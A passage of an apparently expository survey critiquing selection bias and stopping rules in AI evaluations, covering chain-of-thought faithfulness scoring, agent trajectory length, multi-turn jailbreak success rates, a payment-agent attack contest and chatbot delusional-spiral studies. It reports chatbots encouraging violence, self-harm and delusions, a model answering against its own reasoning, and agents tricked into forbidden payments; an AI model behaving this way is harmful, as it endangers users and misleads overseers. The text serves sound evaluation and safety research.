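Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of operations they could edit, from 1 to 11, as a rough measure of difficulty. The covariance of A and C is then exactly the sum of two parts. The first comes from differences between the groups. If a group has both high accuracy and high compliance, filtering on correctness keeps more of that group and raises the score. The second is the average covariance within the groups.

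For GLM-5.3, differences between groups account for 3.1 points of the gap, or 42.8 percent (interval 26.8 to 69.1 percent). The remaining 4.2 points come from differences within groups. This does not mean that difficulty caused 42.8 percent of the gap. When Pan and Pan instead grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the right answer, the share was 26.6 percent.

The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Accuracy fell steadily from 75 percent on one-operation problems to 30 percent on eleven-operation problems. Compliance fell from 92 percent to 38 percent at three operations, but rose to 55 percent at eleven. Two five-operation problems can also differ greatly in difficulty, and that difference would count as covariance within the group. The 4.2 points may therefore include further confounding by difficulty, along with other causes.

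Collider bias would require the model to use a shortcut, such as copying a hint without doing the calculation. To make this possible, Pan and Pan planted in the problems a suggested answer that was right about 72 percent of the time. They detected no use of it in the main runs, so those runs do not demonstrate the collider path.

They don't rule it out either. The detector flagged an answer only if it matched the hint and either the reasoning mentioned the hint or the answer was wrong, so it would have missed a model that silently copied a correct hint. A further check on deepseek-v4-flash compared problems with right and wrong hints. Compliance was 53.8 percent with right hints and 55.4 percent with wrong ones, a difference well within chance, but a model that used hints in both groups could produce similar rates.

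The simplest version of the shortcut theory fits the results badly. It assumes that a model complies exactly when it relies on its reasoning, and that both reasoning and shortcuts always give the right answer. Given each model's accuracy and compliance, this version predicts gaps 6 to 12 times as large as those observed. For deepseek-v4-flash, it also requires the share of problems with a shortcut to be negative.

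### Which answers other studies keep

Pan and Pan also reviewed 18 papers on faithfulness and related tests to see which cases each analysis counted. Several used rules that are easy to confuse with a correctness filter. One team kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, whether or not that answer was right. Another kept pairs of prompts in which adding a hint changed the model's answer to the one the hint suggested, so that answer was correct only if the hint was. Others used correctness to choose training examples or to build a benchmark, but then scored all the test cases.

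The clearest examples of the correctness filter come from two papers, one on shortcuts in solving Putnam mathematics competition problems and one on which reasoning steps matter on a general knowledge test. Both papers also contain analyses without the filter, so labeling either paper "filters on correctness" would be inaccurate. The 18 papers in the review were a targeted selection, so they can't be used to estimate how common the filter is in the field.

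The rules can bias results in different ways. For instance, keeping only questions where the two answers agree removes many cases in which writing out the reasoning changed the answer, where the reasoning is most likely to have mattered. This could partly explain a low faithfulness score on the remaining questions.

### Longer when they fail, and longer when they succeed

When coding agents' runs are compared by length, the result depends heavily on what the comparison holds fixed. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared successful and failed runs by three agents on two sets of software problems. Failed runs were longer on average in every comparison, by 12.6 to 82.5 percent. They suggested that monitoring runs or stopping them early could save computation on attempts that would fail.

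Failed runs were also longer in three of the four task collections in *AgentProcessBench* (2026). In the fourth, a stopping rule cut runs short. These comparisons mix easy and hard tasks. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also finds many failures among long runs, but it notes that length depends on both the task and the agent, so the pattern does not show that changing the limit on actions would raise the success rate.

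Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, collected 9,374 runs by 19 agents, each a combination of a language model and a scaffold, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Nearly every agent attempted every problem once. This was enough data to compare runs in two ways.

They first compared each agent's failures with its own successes. All 19 agents took between 14.0 and 111.9 percent longer when they failed. But all 19 also took more steps on problems that fewer agents solved, so difficulty could explain at least part of the difference.

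They then compared different agents on the same problem, using the 416 problems that some agents solved and others did not. This time the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed runs, and they were longer on 263 of the 416 problems.

Comparing runs on the same problem controls for difficulty but not for the agent's ability. Failures on a problem that most agents solve will come mainly from weak agents, and successes on a problem that few agents solve will come mainly from strong ones. If strong agents also tend to take more steps, successful runs will be longer than failed runs on the same problem even if extra steps don't help any agent. The longer successful runs therefore don't by themselves show that difficulty had hidden a benefit of persistence.

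A small example reproduces both results. A thorough agent always takes 40 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one, and it solves 90 of 100 easy tasks and 60 of 100 hard ones. A quick agent always takes 20 steps on an easy task and 40 on a hard one, and it solves 60 of 100 easy tasks and 20 of 100 hard ones. For a given agent and kind of task, run length has no relation to success.

| Comparison | Average steps, solved | Average steps, failed |
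|---|---|---|
| Thorough agent, all tasks | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Quick agent, all tasks | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Easy tasks, both agents | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| Hard tasks, both agents | 55.0 | 46.7 |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its solved runs, but within each kind of task, the solved runs are longer than the failed ones. Neither pattern is evidence about whether an agent should keep going or stop.

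Mehtiyev and Assunção recognize that agent identity confounds the comparison within problems, and they conclude that length is an ambiguous signal. In their abstract they go further, saying that the correlation reverses once difficulty is controlled and that this reveals it as a confound. This is only half of the explanation, because agent identity confounds the reversed correlation. Their nearly complete grid of agents and problems would allow a regression with a separate term for every agent and every problem. In the small example, such a regression would correctly show no relation between success and length.

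Differences in ability between agents also complicate Mehtiyev and Assunção's more positive findings. Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more problems, with a correlation of 0.68. They suggest that a monitor could flag runs with premature edits. But they also found that the timing of the first edit is largely fixed for each agent, however complex the task. One agent built on the older Claude 3 Opus edited at the start, while one built on Claude Sonnet 4 waited for nine or ten steps. A monitor that flagged early edits might therefore mostly identify weaker agents. To be useful for a single agent, the signal would have to separate that agent's successful runs from its failed ones.

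### The same model on the same task

Comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task can hold both ability and difficulty fixed. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used a benchmark in which 22 models had each attempted 108 tasks three times, with access to tools such as file editors and web search. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. When runs are compared within these combinations, better models or easier tasks can't explain why some runs succeeded and others failed.

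Lee used this design to test whether successful runs keep closer to a standard set of tools, not whether failed runs are longer. The standard set was the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. He measured overlap from 0 to 1, as the number of tools in both the run and the standard set divided by the number in either. Within 488 usable combinations, overlap was 0.060 higher in the successful runs, and 0.053 higher after adjusting for run length.

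The gap was close to zero in the first half of a run and clear only at the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, in which a model strays from the usual path, each unusual tool call makes another more likely, and the run eventually fails. In his data, an unusual call raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would be unusual.

That interpretation assumes that the unusual calls caused the failure. An agent that is already failing may turn to unusual tools because the usual ones have not worked, which would also produce a gap late in the run. Part of the gap may also be built into the measure. In one of Lee's examples, the standard tools fetch data, write a file and mark the task as finished. The failed run never wrote the file, so its failure to complete the task also counted as missing a standard tool.

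Random sampling makes the repeated runs comparable at the start, but it does not vary tool choice independently of whatever else happens later in a run. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved difference between runs could affect both tool choice and success, and he proposes an experiment that changes the tools partway through. His results also apply directly only to the 22.5 percent of combinations with mixed outcomes. In most of the others, the model failed all three times.

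### Is a score for correct answers valid in itself?

A researcher who uses a correctness filter can reply that the filtered score is meant to describe only correct answers, and that an average over those answers is not a biased measure of them. Pan and Pan accept that the score estimates this conditional quantity, which is the right one for some purposes. For example, a company whose tests reject all faulty code before anyone uses it may reasonably want to know about the reasoning behind the code that passes.

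Another argument for the filter is that a correct answer to the edited problem is harder to interpret when the model got the original wrong. It could reflect partly faithful reasoning or coincidence. The four models complied on 38 to 51 percent of such problems, and Pan and Pan acknowledge that including these cases could inflate the unfiltered score.

The reply works less well when researchers compare scores. Suppose two models are equally faithful, at 90 percent on easy problems and 40 percent on hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. Across all problems, both models score 65 percent for faithfulness. The weaker model solves 90 percent of the easy problems and 10 percent of the hard ones, so 90 percent of its correct answers are to easy problems, and its faithfulness score on correct answers alone is 85 percent. The stronger model solves 90 percent of both kinds and scores 65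 percent. Each figure is accurate for that model's correct answers, but the 20-point difference comes entirely from which problems each model solved.

If the two models are successive versions from the same developer, the filter makes faithfulness appear to drift down from 85 to 65 percent as the model improves, because the newer version's correct answers include a larger share of hard problems. Comparing the versions at each level of difficulty would show no change.

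Filtering by success can reverse a ranking of models even when task difficulty does not differ. In a simulation by Pan and Pan, one model relied on its reasoning in 45 percent of cases and another in 70 percent. Among correct answers, the first model relied on its reasoning in 50.4 percent of cases and the second in 30.8 percent. The reversal depended on an extreme assumption, that reasoning almost never led to a right answer unless a shortcut was also available. When they raised the success rate of reasoning alone from 0.1 to 5 percent, the share of simulated models that overtook the second model fell from 41 to 4 percent. At 10 percent, reversals almost disappeared.

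A filtered score can also leave out the cases that matter most for safety. In a small separate test, Pan and Pan told models to rely on a stated "definitive" value that was wrong. The model deepseek-v4-pro followed it in all 12 usable cases, and every answer was wrong. In one representative case, its reasoning reached the right value, but it gave the stated one as its answer, so the answer didn't follow from the written reasoning. A correctness filter would have removed all 12 cases.

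Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, measured how efficiently agents used tools as the share of collected evidence that was necessary for the answer. They calculated the main score only for runs with correct answers, so Mistral-7B, which had none, received no score. Recognizing that this restriction could introduce survivorship bias, they also scored the failed runs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same on successful runs (93.5 and 93.3 percent) but differed more on failed ones (88.4 and 84.9 percent).

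Adding the failures created another problem, because an agent that does almost nothing wastes very little. Mistral-7B scored 95.2 percent on failed runs, the highest of the nine models, probably because it tended to stop when it could not proceed. Kim and colleagues also infer from the lower scores on failed runs that unnecessary tool calls reduce the chance of a correct answer. But harder questions could cause both the extra calls and the wrong answers, so testing that conclusion requires comparing runs on equally difficult questions.

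A reader who has only the filtered score and the accuracy can still bound the score for all answers. GLM-5.3 solved 51.5 percent of the problems and complied on 58.1 percent of those, so it was both correct and compliant on 29.9 percent of all problems. It may have complied on none or all of the other 48.5 percent, so the unfiltered score must lie between 29.9 and 78.4 percent. Without the accuracy, the reader could not calculate even this wide range.

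## Survivorship and stopping rules in multi-turn tests

A red-team test is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. In a multi-turn test, a person or a script usually keeps sending messages until a judge scores a reply as harmful or the conversation reaches a turn limit. This stopping rule can distort the results even if the researchers keep every conversation.

Suppose every reply from a chatbot has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, whatever came before it. A script runs 1,000 conversations and stops each one at the first harmful reply or after ten turns. The table shows the share of harmful replies at each turn under different ways of counting.

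| Conversations counted | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 9 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that are still running | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Those still running that end in harm | 15% | 21% | 53% | 100% |
| All 1,000, repeating the last reply after a stop | 10% | 41% | 61% | 65% |

Only the first row describes the chatbot. The second row rises because it includes only attacks that eventually succeed, so any that haven't succeeded before turn ten must succeed then. The third row rises because a conversation still counts as harmful after it has stopped.

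### Runs at risk

The conversations still running at the start of a turn are the runs at risk. The hazard at that turn, h(t), is the share of them in which the event happens then, as in the first row of the table. Multiplying together the chances of getting through each turn gives the survival probability, the chance that a run is still free of the event after turn t:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

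The cumulative success rate of the attack is 1 − S(t).

Statisticians call a run censored when observation stops before the event happens. A conversation that is still harmless when observation stops at turn ten is censored, since it might have turned harmful at turn eleven or never. In ordinary use, conversations are also censored when people leave. Suppose that 100 conversations begin, 10 turn harmful at turn one, and the users in 30 of the harmless ones then leave. Of the remaining 60 conversations, 6 turn harmful at turn two. The hazard, which is the share of conversations still under observation that turn harmful at a given turn, is 10 percent at both turns, so the cumulative rate is 19 percent. Dividing the 16 harmful conversations by all 100 gives only 16 percent, because it counts everyone who left as safe at turn two. Excluding the people who left gives 16 out of 70, or 23 percent,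 because it omits their 30 harmless first turns.

The 19 percent figure is a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which assumes that the users who left would have faced the same hazard as those who stayed. That is doubtful in chat logs if people leave because the chatbot refused. A scripted test with a fixed limit avoids the problem because nobody leaves early. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies the estimate to dialogues of up to ten turns, where a failure is the first reply to score below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. Its survival curves are good for comparing how long two models last before failing. But a steep fall in one curve doesn't show that the model's hazard is rising, since a constant hazard of 50 percent per turn would leave only one conversation in eight without a failure after three turns.

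### What repeated chances produce

In the example, the attack succeeds in 65 percent of conversations by turn ten, even though the chatbot is exactly as safe at turn ten as at turn one. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) notes that a cumulative success curve cannot fall, so it shows how quickly successes accumulate, not how the risk changes within a conversation.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that automated attacks succeeded 35 percent of the time with one turn and 86 percent of the time with five, and suggests that longer conversations erode a model's defenses. But repetition alone could explain the increase, since five independent tries with a 35 percent chance each would succeed at least once 88 percent of the time. The two rates don't rule out erosion either, because repetition helps less when some requests are much harder than others. If 35 percent of the requests always worked and the rest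 never did, five tries would still succeed only 35 percent of the time.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repetition outside a conversation. They sent Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 50 harmful requests without changing the wording. Their strictest judge found no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. If all the requests were equally hard, a 0.7 percent chance of success per answer would produce that result, and a test with one answer to each of the 50 requests would find no successes about 70 percent of the time.

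Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of harmless answers would find "successes" for half of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. In an informal manual check, Nguyen and his co-authors found successes for about 42 percent of the requests, so most of the effect seems to be real. The figure was 100 percent under a cruder method that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

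### Why a model can seem to harden

Unlike a cumulative curve, the hazard doesn't automatically rise over turns, but it can mislead when some conversations are harder for the attacker than others. Suppose half of 1,000 conversations are easy, with a hazard of 50 percent at every turn, and half are hard, with a hazard of 5 percent.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy conversations at risk | 500 | 250 | 125 | 1 |
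| Hard conversations at risk | 500 | 475 | 451 | 315 |
| Pooled hazard | 27.5% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 5.1% |

Easy conversations end early, leaving mostly hard ones, so the model seems to become more resistant as conversations go on even though the hazard stays constant within each one.

The size of the fall follows from a short calculation. A run with hazard h gets through the turn with probability 1 − h, so runs with low hazards count for more among the survivors. If m is the average hazard before the turn, the average among the survivors is (m − the mean of h²)/(1 − m), which equals

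m − Var(h)/(1 − m)

In the example, the variance is 0.0506 and m is 0.275, so the pooled hazard falls by 7 percentage points. The formula resembles the one for runs that pass a filter, except that selecting survivors lowers the average instead of raising it.

Since a variance is never negative, a mixture of runs with fixed hazards can't produce a rising pooled hazard, so a rise is evidence that the hazard increases in at least some runs. A level pooled hazard is harder to interpret. If both hazards rose by about a third between turns one and two, to 67 and 6.7 percent, the pooled hazard would stay at 27.5 percent and would not show the erosion. Repeating each request many times helps because the team can then estimate a separate hazard curve for each request.

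Real requests vary over a continuous range of difficulty. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Among requests that have resisted N − 1 attempts, the average chance on the next attempt is then

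α/(α + β + N − 1)

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of their simulations, the chance that an attempt succeeds after all earlier ones have failed is 9.1 percent on the first attempt, 3.0 percent on the tenth and 0.4 percent on the hundredth. The share of requests that resist all N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α). About 26 percent would survive 100 attempts and 11 percent 1,000. If every request had the same 9.1 percent chance on each attempt, fewer than one in 10,000 would survive 100 attempts.

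Feng and his co-authors tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models and two judges. Their best estimator used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method that extrapolated directly from each request's observed success rate was off by 12.0 points, largely because it assumed that any request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. One attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth, so a ranking of methods may hold only for a particular number of attempts.

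### Twenty chances to claim a marshmallow

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to 84,540 agent trajectories. Their task copies the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered a child one treat now or two for waiting. At each of up to 20 steps, a model could wait or claim one marshmallow, which ended the run. A model that waited to the end received two. Most of the eight models were small or older, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The researchers varied the persona in the prompt (its age and its liking for marshmallows), whether the model could see other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

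They gave a regression one row for every step at which a run was still at risk, and modeled the hazard as

log(h/(1 − h)) = aₜ + Xb

Here aₜ sets the baseline for step t, X records the model and the test conditions, and b holds the effects of those conditions. The baseline can vary freely from step to step, but each condition multiplies the odds of a claim by the same factor at every step. A child persona multiplied the odds by 8.65 compared with an adult one, which would raise a hazard of 0.5 percent to about 4.2 percent. Requiring the model to question itself raised the odds by 10 percent, and seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference.

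The models claimed a marshmallow in 14,025 runs, or 16.6 percent. The paper's figure of 17.6 percent matches the average across experimental conditions. About 6.2 percent of runs ended at the first step. At each of the other 19 steps, an average of less than 1 percent of the runs still going ended.

Mixing very different runs could produce much of this drop. Among the 13,780 claims whose stated reasons the researchers could classify, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 4,545 and GPT-4o mini made 15. The runs most likely to produce a claim tended to end first, so the remaining runs had models and personas that were less likely to produce one. When the researchers removed the personas from the prompts, the early spike shrank and the hazard became flatter.

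Separate curves for each model are more informative. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly level hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early spike and a second rise over the last six steps. The loss of easy cases can't explain a second rise, so the hazard in those two models probably increased late in at least some runs. One possible cause is that the prompt told the models how many minutes had passed. The regression gives all eight models the same time pattern, so its baseline blends these shapes.

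The stated reasons for claiming also changed over time. Impulse or craving accounted for 42.6 percent of claims in the first six steps but 16.0 percent in the last six, when 19.7 percent cited fatigue. Bogdanov and his co-authors call this a systematic shift and suggest different safeguards for early and late failures. But early and late claims came from different mixes of models. Craving was the most common reason given by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which claimed mostly early, while the two models with a late rise cited fatigue more often. Comparing early and late claims within each model would show how much of the shift remains.

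The study also contains a clear example of survivorship. When agents could see one another's choices, the researchers tracked the fraction of each agent's peers that had already claimed. This fraction can't fall for any one agent, but the average among the agents still waiting sometimes fell, because agents that had seen many claims were more likely to claim and so leave the average.

Quantities that add up over a run can also mislead. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) challenged nine models' initially correct answers for up to eight rounds, following each run until the model gave a wrong answer. They added up the distances in meaning between consecutive user messages. A larger running total was associated with a lower risk of failure, which they interpret as models adapting to gradual change.

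One of the paper's analyses compares conversations at the same turn, so length alone should not explain its result. The researchers argue that a second analysis rules out a statistical artifact, but that analysis summarizes each conversation as a whole. If every message after the first moves the topic by 0.4, a conversation that fails at turn two has a total of 0.4, while one that lasts eight turns has a total of 2.8. If the summary includes these totals, the higher values that seem to protect the model are a result of the conversation lasting longer.

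### When length reveals the outcome

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tried to predict from the shape of a conversation whether an attack would succeed. They ran 7,525 automated attacks of up to eight turns on four models, and 69.6 percent succeeded. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its words or meaning, so a conversation became a path through a space. They trained classifiers on features of the path, such as its length and directness.

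They measured accuracy with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC in the beehive study. Here it is the chance that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure. Their classifiers scored 0.991, where guessing would score 0.5.

The stopping rule explains most of the classifiers' accuracy. Every failed attack ran for eight turns, while successful ones averaged 3.3, so any conversation shorter than eight turns had to be a success. Removing the number of turns from the data made almost no difference, because paths with more turns are longer and the classifiers could use path length instead.

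To remove this clue, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and used the first six turns of each. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the classifier and message representation. They recommend that other studies report results both with and without equalizing conversation length, which would expose the same problem.

However, requiring six turns also selects on the outcome. The remaining 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9 percent were successes, included nearly all of the roughly 2,290 failures but only about 640 of the 5,240 successes, or 12 percent. The lower AUROC therefore measures how well the classifiers separate slow successes from failures. The quick successes may have been easier or harder to recognize. Continuing every conversation to turn eight, even after a success, would have equalized the lengths without excluding the quick successes.

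The filter also weakens the estimate that length accounts for about 95 percent of the classifiers' ability to separate the two groups. The estimate combines an AUROC from all the conversations with one from the filtered set. It also assumes that length is normally distributed with the same spread in successes and failures, but every failure had the same length.

Some of the remaining successes may have come at turn six, in which case the first six turns included the harmful reply. Shorter openings avoid this problem. The table shows results for one of the classifiers and for Llama Guard 4, a filter for harmful content.

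| Turns used | Path classifier, AUROC | Llama Guard 4, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The opening turns seem to contain some information about the outcome. The path classifier flagged conversations after two turns, and 31 percent of those later succeeded, compared with 22 percent of all conversations in the filtered set.

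This modest signal may reflect which model was answering rather than the course of the attack. The four models gave in at very different rates, from 48 to 81 percent, and the classifier had access to their replies, so it could have gained some accuracy by recognizing the model. Model identity would then be a confounder, much like task difficulty. A monitor at turn two also can't identify which conversations will last six turns. A more realistic test would include every conversation still running at turn two and measure how well the classifier predicts which attacks later succeed.

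### More context or more chances

Attacks spread over several turns often have higher success rates than single messages. A ten-turn conversation can give an attacker ten chances, as well as the accumulated context that researchers tend to credit for the difference. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that whether multi-turn tests beat single-turn ones depends on the task and the model, and that methods with higher success rates generally used more queries. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) cut the limit from 50 interactions to 10 and restricted retries. The resulting changes in success rates ranged from a gain of 5 percentage points to a loss of 36.

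A fair comparison therefore gives the attack and the unmodified request the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sampling as many responses to the unmodified request as the attack receives, and plotting success against the number of responses. If at least one of ten separate tries succeeds for 40 percent of requests, and a ten-turn conversation succeeds for 65 percent, the conversation adds 25 percentage points beyond repetition.

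Those 25 points could still come from better wording, since the messages in a conversation change from turn to turn. Sending each message once in a new session would keep both the wording and the number of attempts the same. But messages that refer to earlier replies may no longer make sense.

The conversations being compared must also be the same length, because a model may behave differently after any long conversation. A team can test this by putting the same final message after a harmless conversation of the same length. If the harmful reply is just as likely there, the effect comes from the length of the conversation rather than the content of the earlier turns.

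*TurnWise* (2026) uses a related design to study the quality of answers rather than safety. It compares a model's response in a multi-turn conversation with its response to a matching single-turn prompt. Each side of the comparison has only one response, so extra attempts cannot create a difference.

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 human-written attacks on 14 models, sending either the final message alone or the full sequence of messages. The attacks came from a public contest to trick a simulated bank's payment agent into sending money. Uchibeke's company, which develops authorization checks for AI agents, held the contest.

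The most useful results come from the settings that allowed payments to some recipients but not others. With no authorization check, the agent made a forbidden payment in 10 of 39,324 replays of the final message and in 130 of 37,518 replays of the full sequence. One category of attack accounts for 112 of those 130, nearly all from 103 attempts made in eight contest sessions. Outside that category, the agent made 9 forbidden payments in replays of the final message and 18 in replays of the full sequence. These payments are too few, and come from too few sessions, to show that context helps attacks in general.

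Even within that category, where the counts are 1 and 112, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of context. A full replay gives the agent a chance to pay after every message, while a replay of the final message gives it only one. Extra chances could explain such a large gap only if the earlier messages were far more effective than the last one at getting the agent to pay. Counting only the payments made in response to the final message would show whether the extra chances explain the gap.

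## Conversations collected because they ended in harm

Researchers who study the most serious harms to chatbot users can rarely compare the harmful conversations with similar ones that ended well. The harmful conversations become known because someone was hurt, and nobody collects the others. Researchers who filter their own data, by contrast, could usually go back to the runs they discarded.

In March 2026, Moore and colleagues published a study of 19 people's delusional spirals, in which a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's encouragement reinforce each other. They found some participants through a survey, run from September 2025 to January 2026, in which they asked for chat logs. Others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit that supports people harmed by chatbot use, or through journalists who had investigated their cases.

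One person supplied 31 percent of the messages in the logs, while five people supplied only one conversation each. The main percentages average the participants' individual rates, so the heaviest users don't dominate them. The analyses of the order of events pool all the messages, which gives those users more weight.

The model labeled each message after reading it with the three before it. In a check on 280 randomly chosen messages, ten for each behavior, the model found the behavior in 49 and a majority of the human raters found it in 25, so the reported rates may be too high. For the most sensitive labels, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed suicidal thoughts in 69 of 81 messages and violent thoughts toward others in 82 of 133.

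The sample is good evidence of what such conversations contain. The chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2 percent of their messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of cases and encouraged it in 33.3 percent. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 percent. These are serious failures regardless of how chatbots behave in other conversations. But only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones, so the percentages could be very different in another group.

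Moore and colleagues found that all 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient. This is partly because they excluded logs that showed no delusional behavior, and their list of delusional behaviors includes treating the chatbot as sentient or as a person.

The sample has no unharmed users for comparison, so it can't show which behaviors predict harm. The chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in 65 percent of their messages. Most of the messages with a known model came from conversations with GPT-4o. If GPT-4o affirmed other heavy users just as often, affirmation would not help identify who is at risk.

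*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) also relies on cases selected for their outcome. It analyzes 185 reports of harm, about half of them from relatives, partners and others close to the user. ChatGPT was involved in 68.1 percent of cases, but that doesn't show that it is riskier than its competitors, because it may have more users. Of the 102 reports that described delusions, 50 also described the chatbot validating the belief. Delusions may therefore develop without validation, though a short report could easily leave it out.

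### What came before what

Moore and colleagues report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages. This figure must be an odds ratio, because the chatbots expressed romantic interest too often for the probability to rise sevenfold. If the baseline counts all messages, the probability rises from about 31 to 77 percent.

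The baseline includes messages from all the conversations, many of which had nothing to do with romance. Suppose a tenth of conversations are romantic role-play and all conversations are equally long. In the role-play, the chatbot expresses love in 60 percent of its replies, whatever the user has just said, and it never does so elsewhere. It then expresses love in 6 percent of replies overall but in 60 percent of replies to romantic messages. A romantic message seems to make the chatbot ten times more likely to express love, although it has no effect. Comparing messages within the same conversation would remove most of this problem.

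They also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. Their regression compares messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. But

messages remaining = total messages × (1 − fraction completed)

so at any given fraction, a conversation with twice as many messages remaining is simply twice as long in total. The regression therefore shows that romantic messages tend to occur in longer conversations, not that conversations last longer once romance begins. Moore and colleagues recognize in their abstract that romance could either promote long conversations or result from them, but they conclude that such themes "promoted extremely long conversations". To test that conclusion, they could take conversations that had all reached, say, message 50 and compare how soon they ended with and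 without romance up to that point.

The abstract also suggests that safeguards against romance and claims of sentience may weaken over many turns. But the same pattern would appear without any weakening if people who wanted a romantic companion talked for longer.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses the same logs to test whether the chatbot and the user influence each other. A model with influence in both directions fits the data much better than one without chatbot-to-user influence (likelihood ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters). That rules out chance under the model's assumptions, but with 390,000 messages, even a weak influence can be statistically clear. The better fit also doesn't establish that the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs. If a user is becoming more delusional anyway, the chatbot may pick up a new idea and state it outright before the user does. Its messages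 would then predict the user's next ones without causing them.

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Interviews can reveal what happened outside the chat, such as isolation or lost sleep. But these people knew how their experiences had ended, and that may have affected which early moments they remembered as turning points.

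### Replacing the replies that qualified a conversation

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from 18 people to test newer models. They gave a model a real conversation up to and including one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. A second model scored that reply. The team then discarded it and moved to the next user message in the original transcript. The test contains 677 conversation histories, some used for more than one behavior. The original chatbots' replies serve as the baseline.

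The team chose these histories because the original replies showed the behavior being tested. They divided the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviors, they started with the 10% of windows where it was most common, using a lower threshold for rare behaviors. A model then rated how clearly each window showed the behavior, and eight researchers reviewed the candidates and kept the ones that showed it.

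Because of regression to the mean, new replies should show the behavior less often, even if the same model writes them. Suppose every reply has a 50 percent chance of being delusional. Among windows with ten replies each, the top tenth would average about 77 percent delusional replies by luck, and new replies to the same messages would average 50 percent. The real effect is probably smaller, because some users' messages invite delusional replies much more strongly than others. The original replies also stay in the transcript, which may make the new model more likely to continue in the same way.

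Rerunning the original model measures how much a behavior's rate falls when the model stays the same. Moore, Mock and colleagues reran GPT-4o, which wrote at least 64 percent of the original replies. The table shows how often each behavior appeared.

| Behavior | Original replies | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or platonic attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
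| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |
| Discouraging harm | 25.0% | about 22% | 63.2% |

Under the same test conditions, the rate of delusional behavior is 34.7 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-4o. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original replies gives a larger drop of 70.6 points, but rerunning GPT-4o lowers the rate by 35.9 points on its own.

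Moore, Mock and colleagues give two explanations for GPT-4o's drop. In their results, they say the drop was expected because they had selected harmful conversations. In their discussion, they suggest that the original chatbots may have had different instructions, memories of other conversations or a different version of GPT-4o, and that the test may therefore underestimate harmful behavior in real products. If selection caused the whole drop, the drop would not be evidence that the test underestimates harmful behavior.

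Rerunning GPT-4o on randomly chosen windows from the same logs would help separate the effect of selection from the effect of the changed conditions. Selection could not lower the rate in random windows, so any drop would have to come from the change in conditions. The team chose the windows in the last row of the table because their replies discouraged harm. If the original product had simply been more harmful, GPT-4o should have discouraged harm more often when rerun, but it did so slightly less often. That fits selection better, though the row is based on only 60 histories from a few people.

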